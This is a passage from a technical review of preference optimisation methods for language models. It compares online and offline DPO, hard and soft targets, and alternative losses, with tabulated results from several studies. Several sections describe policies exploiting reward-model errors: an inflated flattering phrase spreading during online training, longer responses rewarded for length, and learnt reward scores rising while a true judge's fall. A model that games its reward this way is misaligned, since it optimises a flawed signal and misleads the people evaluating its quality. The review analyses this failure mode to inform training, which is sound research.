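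Coverage alone doesn't explain the results of Tang and colleagues. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. This policy had the same coverage as the online one, but on most datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. The exception was a dataset of chatbot comparisons, where it came close to the online result. Coverage seemed to matter more with larger policies, and with a simpler loss that only trains the policy to imitate the winning responses.

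The shuffling experiment suggests that the policy has to train on responses when it is likely to write something similar. A little shuffling did no harm, which fits the success of semi-online training. When Tang and colleagues built an offline dataset from the responses of a fully trained online policy, the new policy improved only slightly on its starting point, despite the quality of those responses. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better. This makes sense, because changing the relative probability of two responses that a policy almost never writes has little direct effect on its behaviour.

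Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) object in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that labelling fresh responses with a reward model trained on the original pairs adds no information about human preferences, by the data-processing inequality mentioned earlier. They prove that online and offline training have the same optimum if the policy and the reward model can represent the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. But when they trained Pythia models to summarise posts, using the same pairs and the DPO loss for both methods, online training did better by 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of data.

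Their explanation relies on judging being easier to learn than writing, an idea that Razin and colleagues tested with Hamiltonian cycles. Online training first finds a simple reward model and then only has to search the policies that are optimal for it, while offline DPO searches all policies. If this is right, the gap between online and offline training should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and they tested two such cases. With two-word summaries, a round of online DPO improved the offline policy's win rate by only about 1 point. When the reward was word overlap with a particular human summary, which a judge can't measure without knowing that summary, online training didn't help at all.

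Both results have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so offline data cover them much better. And a reward model without access to the human summary is probably inaccurate, which would make online training fail regardless of why it usually succeeds.

If online training does better only because reward models are easier to learn, soft targets should close much of the gap, since they give the offline policy the reward model's judgements. If training on fresh responses helps in itself, a gap should remain.

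Two experiments suggest that it helps to train on responses from the current policy. In one, Swamy and colleagues ran offline DPO on pairs that the starting model had written and GPT-4o had labelled. Training instead on new responses from the starting model, labelled by a reward model, gave about the same result, but a further round on the DPO-trained policy's own responses improved that policy. In Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction-following runs, offline DPO already used the reward model's labels and still did much worse than online training. Both experiments used hard labels, so they don't show how much it would have helped to use the size of the score gap as well.

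### Repeated scoring and reward model errors

Fresh responses also expose the policy to more of the reward model's errors. Suppose that 1% of the reference model's responses contain a flattering phrase, that the reward model scores these responses 3 points too high, and that all responses are otherwise equally good. At the RLHF optimum, the phrase appears in 17% of responses with β = 1 and in 80% with β = 0.5. During online training, responses with the phrase get a high advantage, so each update makes the phrase more common and the next batch contains more responses with inflated scores.

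In an offline dataset drawn from the reference model, about 2% of the pairs would have the phrase in exactly one response. Their targets would be wrong, but training wouldn't add more such pairs. Reward model errors that no stored response triggers would never affect the targets.

This protection is only partial. If an error affects many pairs, as a preference for long answers would, the policy can learn it and apply it to other prompts. An offline policy can also drift towards text that the reward model never scored. Tang and colleagues saw win rates rise and then fall as KL divergence increased, in both online and offline training. In the online runs, the smaller preference model also became less accurate as the policy moved away from that model's training data.

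He et al. found that at high KL divergence, the implicit margins of their online policies agreed with human labels less than half the time, which they attribute to exploitation of the reward model. But Tang et al. found accuracies below 50% in online policies that wrote better responses than the offline ones. Low accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is therefore weak evidence that the responses have become worse.

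In Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction-following runs, responses grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. To adjust for this, they chose checkpoints using a length-normalised reward. NVIDIA advises developers to track response length, KL divergence and performance on separate tasks, because average reward can rise either when responses improve or when the model being trained gets better at exploiting the reward model.

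## Do soft targets do better in experiments?

A controlled test trains two policies on the same pairs, with labels from the same reward model, and changes only whether those labels are hard or soft. Few experiments do exactly this. Others compare a dataset's own labels with a reward model's soft targets, so any gain could come from either a better labeller or softer labels. Published results range from slightly worse than DPO to clearly better.

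### A small model with noisy labels

Zhang and colleagues tested DP3O, their mixture of hard labels and soft targets, on single-turn conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model on the dataset's preferences. They treated this "gold" model as the ground truth, using it to relabel the pairs and later to evaluate the trained policies, which were Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters. The soft targets came from another Pythia-2.8B trained on the relabelled pairs, so DP3O used no preference data beyond what DPO used.

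Each offline method made one pass over about 4,700 training prompts, with β = 0.05 and the same learning rate. Iterative DPO had three rounds. In each, the policy wrote eight responses to a third of the prompts, and DPO trained on the pair that the preference model scored furthest apart. The win rates below show how often the gold reward model scored a policy's response higher than the alternative:

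| Method | Against starting model | Against dataset's preferred response | Average | Reward gain | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 63.3% | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| cDPO | 71.2% | 38.2% | 54.7% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Mixed soft target (DP3O) | 82.7% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO | 84.3% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 1.71 | 2.67 |

The mixed target beat DPO by 4.7 points on average. With 2,500 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of at most 1 point, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the difference. The results could still vary between training runs, and the table doesn't show by how much.

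Zhang and colleagues call DP3O's performance "comparable" to that of iterative DPO. This is fair for win rates against the starting model, which differ by less than 2 points, but iterative DPO is almost 8 points ahead against the dataset's preferred responses. DP3O closes half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO in average win rate, but only about a third of the gap in reward. It takes 42% less time than iterative DPO. Much of its extra time over DPO is spent fitting the preference model, a step that a developer with a pretrained reward model could skip.

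Constant smoothing (cDPO) did worse than no smoothing. Zhang and colleagues set cDPO's noise rate to 0.3 to match how often labels in their setup favour the lower-scored response. But repeated hard labels already average to a soft target, so cDPO smooths the target a second time. If labellers split 70 to 30, cDPO moves the average target from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A lower noise rate might have made cDPO a stronger baseline.

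The experiments varied α, the weight on the hard label. Every tested value below 1 beat α = 1, which is ordinary DPO. With α = 0, soft targets from an implicit preference model gave a lower win rate and a smaller reward gain than soft targets from the explicit one.

Lowering α, though, both softens the label and replaces the dataset's label with the preference model's. An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to separating these effects. Iterative DPO had an average win rate of 72.7% with hard labels from the explicit preference model and 74.3% with that model's probabilities as soft targets, a difference not much larger than the sampling error. Hard labels from an implicit preference model gave only 66.8%, so changing the labeller made almost four times as much difference as softening the labels.

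### What happens with more label noise?

Zhang and colleagues then flipped some of the training labels at random and kept the judge unchanged. These are the average win rates:

| Method | No added noise | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| rDPO | 58.3% | 55.0% | 37.1% |
| Mixed soft target (DP3O) | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

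DP3O's lead over DPO grew from 4.7 points to 10.5 at 30% noise, then shrank to 2.3 at 45%, where there was little left for any method to learn. Iterative DPO fell behind DP3O at 30% noise. At 45%, it got worse with every round, and after the third it beat its starting model only 16.8% of the time.

Some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose the first response in a pair would win 90% of the original labels. After 45% of labels flip, it wins 54%. A preference model that has learned this correctly gives a soft target of 0.54, which barely moves the policy. Iterative DPO converts that 0.54 into a hard label. It also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses, which tends to select those the preference model scores least accurately. Each round then starts from a policy that has already learned the previous round's mistakes.

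### Larger models and standard benchmarks

In a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. The preference model again started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same pairs. The AlpacaEval figures below are win rates corrected for response length. GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics, and the last column averages it with five other tests of knowledge and reasoning.

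| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | Six-test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, starting model | 8.4 | 28.1 | 57.3 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 15.1 | 21.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-7B, DP3O | 17.6 | 23.5 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, starting model | 6.2 | 46.3 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 18.2 | 38.7 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, DP3O | 19.3 | 43.3 | 65.3 |

DP3O beat DPO on all three measures, but the AlpacaEval gains are small. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points. Without the length correction, DPO was slightly ahead on Llama-3-8B, at 15.5% to 15.3%. The two methods tied on MT-Bench, where a GPT-4 model scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. The baseline results came from an earlier paper by Meng and colleagues, so differences in training code could explain part of the gap.

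For Mistral-7B, the paper's method leads the strongest baseline, the squared-error method of Fisch and colleagues, by 1.0 point. That baseline scored 16.6. The paper reports this lead as 2.5 points, but that is the lead over DPO in the same table.

DP3O also made both models worse at mathematics than they were before preference training. GSM8K accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Mistral-7B and 3.0 for Llama-3-8B. DPO lowered accuracy more, by 6.4 and 7.7 points, but two other offline methods, SLiC-HF and CPO, raised it for both models. DP3O's higher six-test average comes largely from TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, where Mistral-7B's score rose from 40.4 to 54.2.

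### A strong reward model as both labeller and judge

Sun and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of hard and soft targets. They fine-tuned Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, used each to generate several responses to 120,000 chat prompts, and scored the responses with NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-RM. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and another at random as the rejected one. DPO training used the order of the two scores, and offline RPO training used the soft target. They then evaluated the trained policies with the same reward model.

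The figures below are win rates against the starting model. The 8B figures are averages of three runs with 95% confidence intervals, while the 70B figures come from single runs.

| Training | 8B, chat prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval prompts | 70B, chat prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 71.6 ± 2.0 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| Offline soft targets, two responses | 69.1 ± 1.5 | 72.8 ± 0.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
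| Offline soft targets, four responses | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 72.3 ± 0.3 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Online soft targets, true judge | 78.6 ± 0.1 | 77.9 ± 1.0 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Online RLOO, true judge | 77.9 ± 0.5 | 74.8 ± 1.1 | 78.5 | 76.1 |
| Online soft targets, learnt reward model | 57.3 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 52.9 | 52.2 |

At 8B, offline soft targets do slightly worse than DPO on the chat prompts and slightly better on the AlpacaEval prompts, with overlapping intervals in both cases. At 70B, soft targets trail by 3.0 and 1.3 points. Each of those win rates has a standard error of more than a point, so this is weak evidence that soft targets are worse, but stronger evidence that they bring no large gain under these conditions.

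Online soft targets did best when the true judge was available during training. They beat offline soft targets with four responses by 4.5 to 8.6 points. They also beat RLOO, particularly at 70B, where several RLOO runs crashed. RLOO also uses the size of the score differences, and Sun and colleagues didn't run online DPO, so these results don't show whether soft labels work better than hard labels in online training.

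The last row covers developers who have only preference pairs. Sun and colleagues trained a new reward model on the 120,000 pairs and used it for online training in place of the true judge. The 8B policy beat its starting model 57.3% of the time, far below offline DPO's 70.5%, and the 70B policy barely improved. The new reward model's scores kept rising during training while the true judge's scores fell, the usual sign of a policy exploiting its reward model.

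The table doesn't include offline training on soft targets from the learnt reward model. Its offline soft targets came from the true judge's scores, which a developer with only preference pairs wouldn't have. A developer in that position could use the learnt model's targets instead, but they might do worse than DPO.

Sun and colleagues also repeated soft-target training for three rounds on the 70B model. They updated the reference model each round, as in the Nemotron-4 recipe, and the offline version generated new responses between rounds. On the chat prompts, the offline version's win rate rose from 75.9% to 85.2% and then 90.3%. The online version went from 85.7% to 88.3% and then 90.1%, so the offline version had caught up by the third round. They tested repeated DPO only at 8B, but it also improved every round, reaching 83.0%, so the gains from repetition can't be credited to soft targets.

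### Ratings and votes instead of a reward model

Kim and colleagues computed soft targets from scores already attached to the responses. In UltraFeedback these are GPT-4's ratings. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains answers to Reddit questions, they are net votes from Reddit users. DPO used the order of the same scores, so the policies differed in how they used the scores and not in who provided them. GPT-4 judged the results on MT-Bench:

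| Model | Dataset | Starting model | DPO | Soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B | SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B | SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

On UltraFeedback, the gains were 0.01 and 0.13 points. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gained 0.17 points. On SHP, the gains were 0.44 and 0.74 points, and DPO made the 7B model worse than it was before preference training.

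A gain of 0.13 on MT-Bench may well be noise. When Kim and colleagues dropped the 6% of UltraFeedback pairs with tied ratings, the 7B model's DPO score fell from 7.40 to 6.93. That drop is more than three times the apparent benefit of soft targets, and the labels on those pairs carry no information about quality, which suggests that the benchmark is unstable. In one run by Sun and colleagues, the average reward rose steadily while the MT-Bench score fluctuated too much to show a trend. Kim and colleagues also reported each method's score from the checkpoint that did best on MT-Bench, which tends to inflate the scores.

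The SHP gain of 0.74 is more convincing, and it may be larger because the vote differences vary so widely. Kim and colleagues deliberately sampled the whole range, so a quarter of the pairs differ by at most 2 votes and another quarter by at most 7, while the largest differences run from 27 votes to 43,000. The scale they chose for the 7B model corresponds to τ = 3.3, which gives a target of 0.57 for a 1-vote lead, 0.65 for 2 votes and 0.95 for 10.

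In one example, a Reddit user asks why Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, is so bad at exterminating humans. Two answers have 142 and 140 votes, a difference that is almost no evidence about which is better. The DPO policy's implicit preference probability for the first answer was 0.96, compared to 0.69 with soft targets.

On SHP, filtering the data gave much of this benefit without soft targets. When Kim and colleagues removed pairs with vote differences of 5 or less and ran ordinary DPO on the remaining 57%, the 7B model scored 7.08, which is 80% of the way from DPO's 6.49 to the soft-target score of 7.23. On UltraFeedback, every filtered version scored below unfiltered DPO. Constant smoothing also failed there, with cDPO scoring 7.12 at noise rates of both 0.1 and 0.2.

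Soft targets also held up better over repeated passes through UltraFeedback. In the third pass, the DPO policy's margins on validation pairs rose sharply and its MT-Bench score dropped. The soft-target policy had scored lower than DPO after the first pass, but in the third its margins stayed moderate and its score improved. This is consistent with the soft-target loss being minimized at a finite margin. A developer who makes only one pass may see little of this advantage.

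The soft-target policies judged other models' responses more accurately overall. On RewardBench, the 7B policy averaged 75.6%, compared with 73.0% for DPO. It scored 6 points higher on reasoning but 2.6 points lower on safety.

### Why do the results differ?

The next table lists the main comparisons of hard and soft targets. The first four rows give win rates, and the last two give MT-Bench scores.

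| Experiment | Source of hard labels | Source of soft targets | Judge | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, offline | Gold reward model | Preference model fitted to the hard labels | Gold reward model | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, iterative | Fitted preference model | Same preference model | Gold reward model | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Sun and colleagues, 8B | Nemotron reward model | Same reward model | Same reward model | 70.5% | 69.1% |
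| Sun and colleagues, 70B | Nemotron reward model | Same reward model | Same reward model | 81.7% | 78.7% |
| Kim and colleagues, UltraFeedback 7B | GPT-4 ratings | GPT-4 ratings | GPT-4 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Kim and colleagues, SHP 7B | Reddit votes | Reddit votes | GPT-4 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

Label noise is the explanation that best fits the pattern. The experiment by Sun and colleagues had no label noise, because the chosen response was always the one the judge scored higher. Soft targets could give the policy information about how much better that response was, but there were no wrong labels to soften. The two largest gains came from SHP, where a couple of votes often decide the label, and from the offline experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where about 30% of labels went against the judge's scores.

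The difference in dataset size supports the same conclusion. Label noise matters less with more data, and Zhang and colleagues used about 4,700 training prompts while Sun and colleagues used 120,000.

How developers choose the pairs determines how far the soft targets are from 1. Suppose the scores of responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Two random responses then differ by 1.13 on average. The best of eight responses scores on average 1.63 higher than a random one of the other seven, and 2.85 higher than the worst. At τ = 1, these gaps give targets of 0.76, 0.84 and 0.95. So when a developer pairs the best response with the worst, as in iterative DPO, the hard label is close to the soft target. This may be why softening the labels added only 1.6 points there.

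The quality of the reward model matters at least as much as the form of the label. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, a separate language model defined the true preferences, and three different models supplied soft targets with α = 0:

| Source of soft targets | Accuracy | Calibration error | Policy's win rate over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit preference model | 82.4% | 0.24 | 77.1% |
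| Gemma-2B, trained to compare responses | 68.3% | 0.32 | 74.8% |
| Gemma-2B, prompted to compare responses | 52.2% | 0.46 | 70.4% |

Better teachers produced better policies, but the differences in win rate were surprisingly small. The prompted model was hardly more accurate than chance, yet the policy trained on its targets still beat the starting model 70% of the time. Beating the starting model may be too easy a test to distinguish good soft targets from poor ones.

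A learnt preference model helped Zhang and colleagues but failed in the online runs of Sun and colleagues. The difference probably comes from how each policy used the model. DP3O scores a fixed set of responses, and iterative DPO generates new ones only three times, whereas an online policy can exploit the model's errors at every step. Sun and colleagues also expect less exploitation when training uses a few offline rounds, but adding label noise removed this protection for iterative DPO.

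The experiments also differed in tuning. Zhang and colleagues gave every method in their small-model experiment the same β and learning rate. The best β for hard labels may not be the best for soft ones, so tuning DPO separately might have closed some of the gap. Sun and colleagues selected the best settings for each method, including the temperature for soft targets, but they don't report which temperature they chose. If it was near the sharp end of their range, where soft targets are almost hard labels, one would expect a tie with DPO.

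None of the three studies compares training on human labels with training on soft targets from a reward model trained on other preference data, although many developers face this choice. A good test would also include hard labels from that reward model, to separate the benefit of using its labels from the benefit of making them soft. It would evaluate the trained models with a judge unrelated to the reward model.

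In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) took preference probabilities for UltraFeedback from Eurus-7B, a pretrained reward model, and used them to train Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft language model. Their method, DPO-PRO, makes each soft target less favourable to the response the policy currently prefers. At its strongest setting, a target of 0.69 for the first response drops to 0.54 when the policy favours that response. The shift is largest for targets near 0.5 and disappears at 0 and 1.

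Kim, Verma and colleagues compared each policy's responses with the dataset's chosen ones. When the judge was Eurus-7B, the reward model that supplied the labels, DPO-PRO with its mildest setting won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO won 29.8%. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same two policies, DPO was slightly ahead, at 43.8% to 43.2%. A gain measured by the reward model that supplied the labels can therefore disappear with a different judge. The results aren't a clean test of hard against soft labels, because the paper writes the DPO loss in terms of preference probabilities and the DPO baseline may have used soft targets too.

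A policy can score well with a related judge by learning its quirks, such as a bias towards long answers. Soft targets carry more detail about the labeller's scores than hard labels do, so a related judge might favour policies trained on them. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, soft targets gave no improvement even though the labeller and the judge were the same model, which counts against this as a general rule. The SHP result is the hardest to explain this way, because Reddit users supplied the votes and GPT-4 did the judging.

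## Which other offline losses use the same score gap?

Several losses besides binary cross-entropy can train a policy on a reward model's score gap. Most of them need only the same stored scores and log-probabilities, so switching between them takes a line or two of code. They differ in their target for the margin m and in how strongly they push m toward it. We measure that push by the loss's pull, which is minus its derivative with respect to m. For cross-entropy, the pull is q − p. In the formulas below, y₁ is the response with the higher score, so Δr is never negative.

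### Squared error

The simplest alternative sets the scaled gap as the target for the margin:

L = (m − Δr/τ)².

Fisch and colleagues use this loss with τ = 1 and call the method distilled DPO. Like cross-entropy, it is lowest at m = Δr/τ, so the two losses share an optimum if the policy can fit every pair. They differ in their gradients. The negative gradient of the squared error with respect to m is 2(Δr/τ − m), and its size grows without limit as the error grows. The gradient of cross-entropy can't exceed 1 in size, because it is the difference between two probabilities, q and p.

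The difference matters most when the gap is very large. Take a gap of 12 at τ = 1, or equivalently a gap of 1.2 at τ = 0.1:

| Margin reached | Cross-entropy pull | Squared-error pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 24 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 18 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 12 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

At a margin of 6, the policy's preference probability is 0.998, so the cross-entropy gradient is almost zero, while the squared-error gradient is still half its initial size. Both losses have their optimum at a margin of 12. With β = 0.1, that is a log-ratio gap of 120 nats, which changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 10⁵². In practice, only squared error would move the policy anywhere near this optimum.

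That is a disadvantage if the large gap is a scoring error. Suppose ten pairs are so alike that the policy gives them all the same margin. Nine have a gap of 0.8, and the tenth has an erroneous gap of 12. Squared error gives a margin equal to the average gap, 1.92. Cross-entropy averages the targets, which gives 0.721 and corresponds to a margin of 0.95. Squared error does better when the errors cancel out, though. In the earlier example, where the measured gap was 2.8 half the time and −1.2 the other half, squared error gives the correct margin of 0.8, while cross-entropy gives 0.35.

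Fisch and colleagues point out that identity preference optimization (IPO) is a special case of their loss, with a reward of 1 for the labelled winner and 0 for the loser. Every pair therefore has a reward gap of 1, and the loss is (m − 1)². Like constant smoothing, IPO has a finite optimum that is the same for near ties and clear wins. Averaging the IPO loss over a soft label q gives (m − (2q − 1))² plus a constant. The target, 2q − 1, runs from 0 for a tie to 1 for a certain win, so an erroneous reward gap of 12 can have little effect.

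In Fisch and colleagues' experiments, distillation performed about as well as earlier direct methods when the preference data were unbiased. Nath and colleagues combine a squared error on reward differences with a second term that uses hard labels. They also drop the reference model. This saves memory, but the derivation that links the squared error to RLHF no longer applies.

### REBEL

*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the squared error in repeated rounds. Its loss is (mₜ − Δr)², where mₜ is the implicit margin measured relative to πₜ, the policy at the start of the round, instead of the original reference model. By default, πₜ generates at least one of the two responses, and the other can come from an offline dataset.

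Two experiments test whether the size of the score gap helps. DPO and the squared-error loss train on pairs built the same way and scored by the same reward model, but DPO uses only the order of the scores.

| Test | Pairs | DPO | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia-1.4B | Two responses from the current policy | 47.2 | 55.1 |
| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | Two responses from the current policy | 63.1 | 70.2 |
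| AlpacaEval, Llama-3-8B | Best and worst of five from the starting model | 44.9 | 48.3 |
| ArenaHard, Llama-3-8B | Best and worst of five from the starting model | 34.0 | 34.5 |

The summary figures are win rates against human-written summaries, judged by GPT-4 and averaged over three runs. The gains of 7 to 8 points are much larger than the variation between runs. The chat gains are smaller. Without the correction for response length, the AlpacaEval scores are nearly equal, at 41.6 for DPO and 41.8 for squared error.

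The way the pairs were chosen may explain the difference. If scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of five responses differ on average by about twice as much as two random ones. Random pairs therefore include more near ties, where the size of the score gap is more informative than which score is higher. The summary runs also generated new responses throughout training, so a small advantage could build up. The chat comparison is closer to offline training, because the starting model wrote all the responses in advance. Two further rounds of training in the chat comparison raised AlpacaEval to about 50 but lowered ArenaHard to about 30, and Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting.

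### Several responses at once

In the many-response form of cross-entropy described earlier, a softmax turns K scores into targets:

q_k = exp(r_k/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ).

The loss is −Σ q_k log p_k, where q_k are the softmax targets and p_k are the policy's matching probabilities. InfoNCA, the method in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024), uses targets of this kind.

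At τ = 1, four responses with scores of 2.0, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3 have targets of 0.54, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.10. If the policy starts with p_k = 0.25 for each, the pulls on their log-probabilities are proportional to 0.29, −0.01, −0.13 and −0.15. The second response gets almost no pull, even though its score is above the average of 1.0, because the softmax gives so much weight to the first. At the optimum, the margin of each of the six pairs equals its scaled score gap.

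### Reverse KL

Ji and colleagues blame the direction of the KL divergence for soft-target DPO's decline from four to eight responses, mentioned earlier. Their method, EXO, swaps the two arguments. For two responses, the loss is

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The optimum is still m = Δr/τ, and the EXO pull is p(1 − p)(Δr/τ − m). This is the squared-error pull multiplied by p(1 − p)/2, so it fades when the policy is confident in either direction, even when it is wrong. If the scaled gap Δr/τ is 3, the EXO pull falls from 0.75 at m = 0 to 0.27 at m = −3, where the policy strongly favours the worse response. The cross-entropy pull rises from 0.45 to 0.91 between the same two points.

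EXO can't use hard labels directly, because its loss is infinite when q = 1. For ordinary preference pairs, Ji and colleagues set the winner's target to 0.999, which gives an optimal margin of 6.9.

The case for EXO rests on what happens when the policy can't represent the optimal policy π*. Suppose π* writes a formal answer 48% of the time, a friendly one 48% of the time and an awkward mixture of the two 4% of the time. A limited policy might have to choose between these two compromises:

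| Policy | Formal | Mixture | Friendly | KL(π* ‖ π) | KL(π ‖ π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Concentrated | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 0.56 |

Soft-target cross-entropy minimizes KL(π* ‖ π), which is lower for the spread-out policy. That policy is a mean-seeking fit and produces the awkward mixture 40% of the time. KL(π ‖ π*) is lower for the concentrated policy, a mode-seeking fit that almost never produces the friendly style. Ji and colleagues prove that with enough responses per prompt, EXO's gradient points in the same direction as RLHF's, whether or not the policy can represent π*.

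They compared the losses on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with Pythia-2.8B as both policy and reward model. For the methods marked "scores", the starting model wrote four responses per prompt and the reward model scored them. The figures are win rates in percent:

| Method | Reward model, against starting model | Reward model, against dataset's chosen summary | GPT-4, against starting model | GPT-4, against dataset's chosen summary |
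|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard labels | 68.3 | 23.7 | 57.0 | 30.5 |
| EXO, hard labels | 92.5 | 60.1 | 83.0 | 55.0 |
| Soft-target DPO, scores | 82.7 | 39.8 | 70.0 | 41.0 |
| EXO, scores | 97.3 | 76.4 | 88.5 | 64.0 |
| PPO | 93.2 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 52.0 |
| Best of 128 | 99.3 | 75.8 | 83.5 | 60.0 |

The last row needs no policy training. It takes the highest-scoring of 128 responses from the starting model, which makes each answer expensive.

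When GPT-4 compared each model's outputs with the starting model's, soft-target DPO's win rate was 13 points higher than hard-label DPO's, and EXO's was another 18.5 points higher. The test used only 100 prompts, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, EXO's lead over soft-target DPO was smaller (83.5% against 75.5%), and soft-target DPO was ahead of PPO (66.5%) and about level with hard-label EXO (73.0%). Ji and colleagues also report a third test, with a 6-billion-parameter model and a wider range of instructions, in which EXO led its closest competitor by 10% according to GPT-4 and 5% according to human judges.

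The TL;DR table may exaggerate the effect of the KL direction. Both losses used τ and β values supported by tuning runs on EXO, so soft-target DPO might have done better with values tuned for it. The soft-target runs also trained on different responses, and more of them per prompt, than hard-label DPO, so the gain over hard-label DPO isn't due to softer labels alone.

### Offsets

An offset turns the gap into a minimum for the margin. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract a number Δ from the margin before applying the DPO loss:

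L = −log σ(m − Δ), where Δ = α · f(Δr).

Here f is an increasing function and α sets the strength of the offset. With α = 0, the loss is ordinary DPO. DPO can be read as maximising the chance that the winner's implicit reward exceeds the loser's after adding random noise to both. The offset version maximises the chance that it exceeds the loser's by at least Δ.

With an offset of Δ, the pull on the margin m is σ(Δ − m). For the pair with a gap of 0.8, an offset of 0.8 gives a pull of 0.69 at the start, where m = 0, and 0.5 at m = 0.8, where the pull from cross-entropy is zero. The pull from the offset loss never reaches zero, so its optimal margin is still infinite.

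By default, though, Amini and colleagues use the logarithm of the gap as the offset, which is negative for gaps below 1. At the start of training, the pull is then Δr/(1 + Δr), which is 0.75 for a gap of 3, 0.5 for a gap of 1 and 0.09 for a gap of 0.1. Compared with DPO, the loss pushes the model toward a larger margin on clear wins but has almost no effect on near ties.

The second effect may explain much of the method's success. In one experiment, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews, with rewards of 0 to 0.5 for negative reviews and 1.5 to 2 for positive ones. Two reviews with opposite sentiment differ by 1 to 2 points, so their offset is between 0 and 0.69. Two reviews with the same sentiment differ by at most 0.5, so their offset is −0.69 or lower. Amini and colleagues tried using the gap itself as the offset, which is never negative. This still outperformed DPO, but it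 reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of around 1, while the logarithm of the gap reached the same reward at around 0.4.

They trained models with DPO and the offset method at many values of β and looked for the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence. With 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 training pairs, the offset method produced 100%, 66% and 100% of the best trade-offs. When they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to avoid toxic text with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, the offset method cut toxicity almost in half, while DPO barely reduced it.

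The evidence from summarisation is weaker. With offsets set from human quality scores, the method won 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 of 100 comparisons against DPO at five sampling temperatures, and only the 62 is clearly better than chance.

### Geometric averaging

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) multiplies the margin by a confidence factor:

L = −log σ((2q − 1) · m).

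The formula comes from replacing the winner's probability in the DPO loss with π(y₁|x)^q · π(y₂|x)^(1−q) and the loser's with π(y₁|x)^(1−q) · π(y₂|x)^q. The factor 2q − 1 is 1 for a hard label and 0 for a tie.

At m = 0, the geometric loss has the same pull as cross-entropy, q − 0.5. For the pair with q = 0.690, it still has a pull of 0.16 at m = 0.8, where cross-entropy has none. At m = 3, its pull is 0.09, about twice that of DPO. So a mild preference starts with a weak pull that fades slowly, and the optimal margin is infinite unless the pair is an exact tie. On an exact tie, the geometric loss has no pull at any margin, whereas cross-entropy pulls the policy back to the reference model's odds if it has drifted.

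The paper's experiments are also a controlled test of soft-target cross-entropy, which it calls cDPO, a name that elsewhere means constant smoothing. A large language model, PaLM 2-L, supplied a preference probability for each pair. DPO used only which response was more likely to win, while the other two losses used the probability itself. The policies were all versions of the smaller PaLM 2-XS. These are their win rates against responses from PaLM 2-L, with PaLM 2-L also as the judge:

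| Dataset | DPO | Soft-target cross-entropy | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic, helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic, harmless | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday plans, confident labels removed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Geometric averaging scored about 2 points higher than DPO on all five datasets. Cross-entropy scored lower than DPO on four of them, and it did worst where most labels had only moderate confidence. But it predicted preferences best of the three, especially for responses from models not seen in training, where DPO's accuracy fell from 94% to between 62% and 66%.

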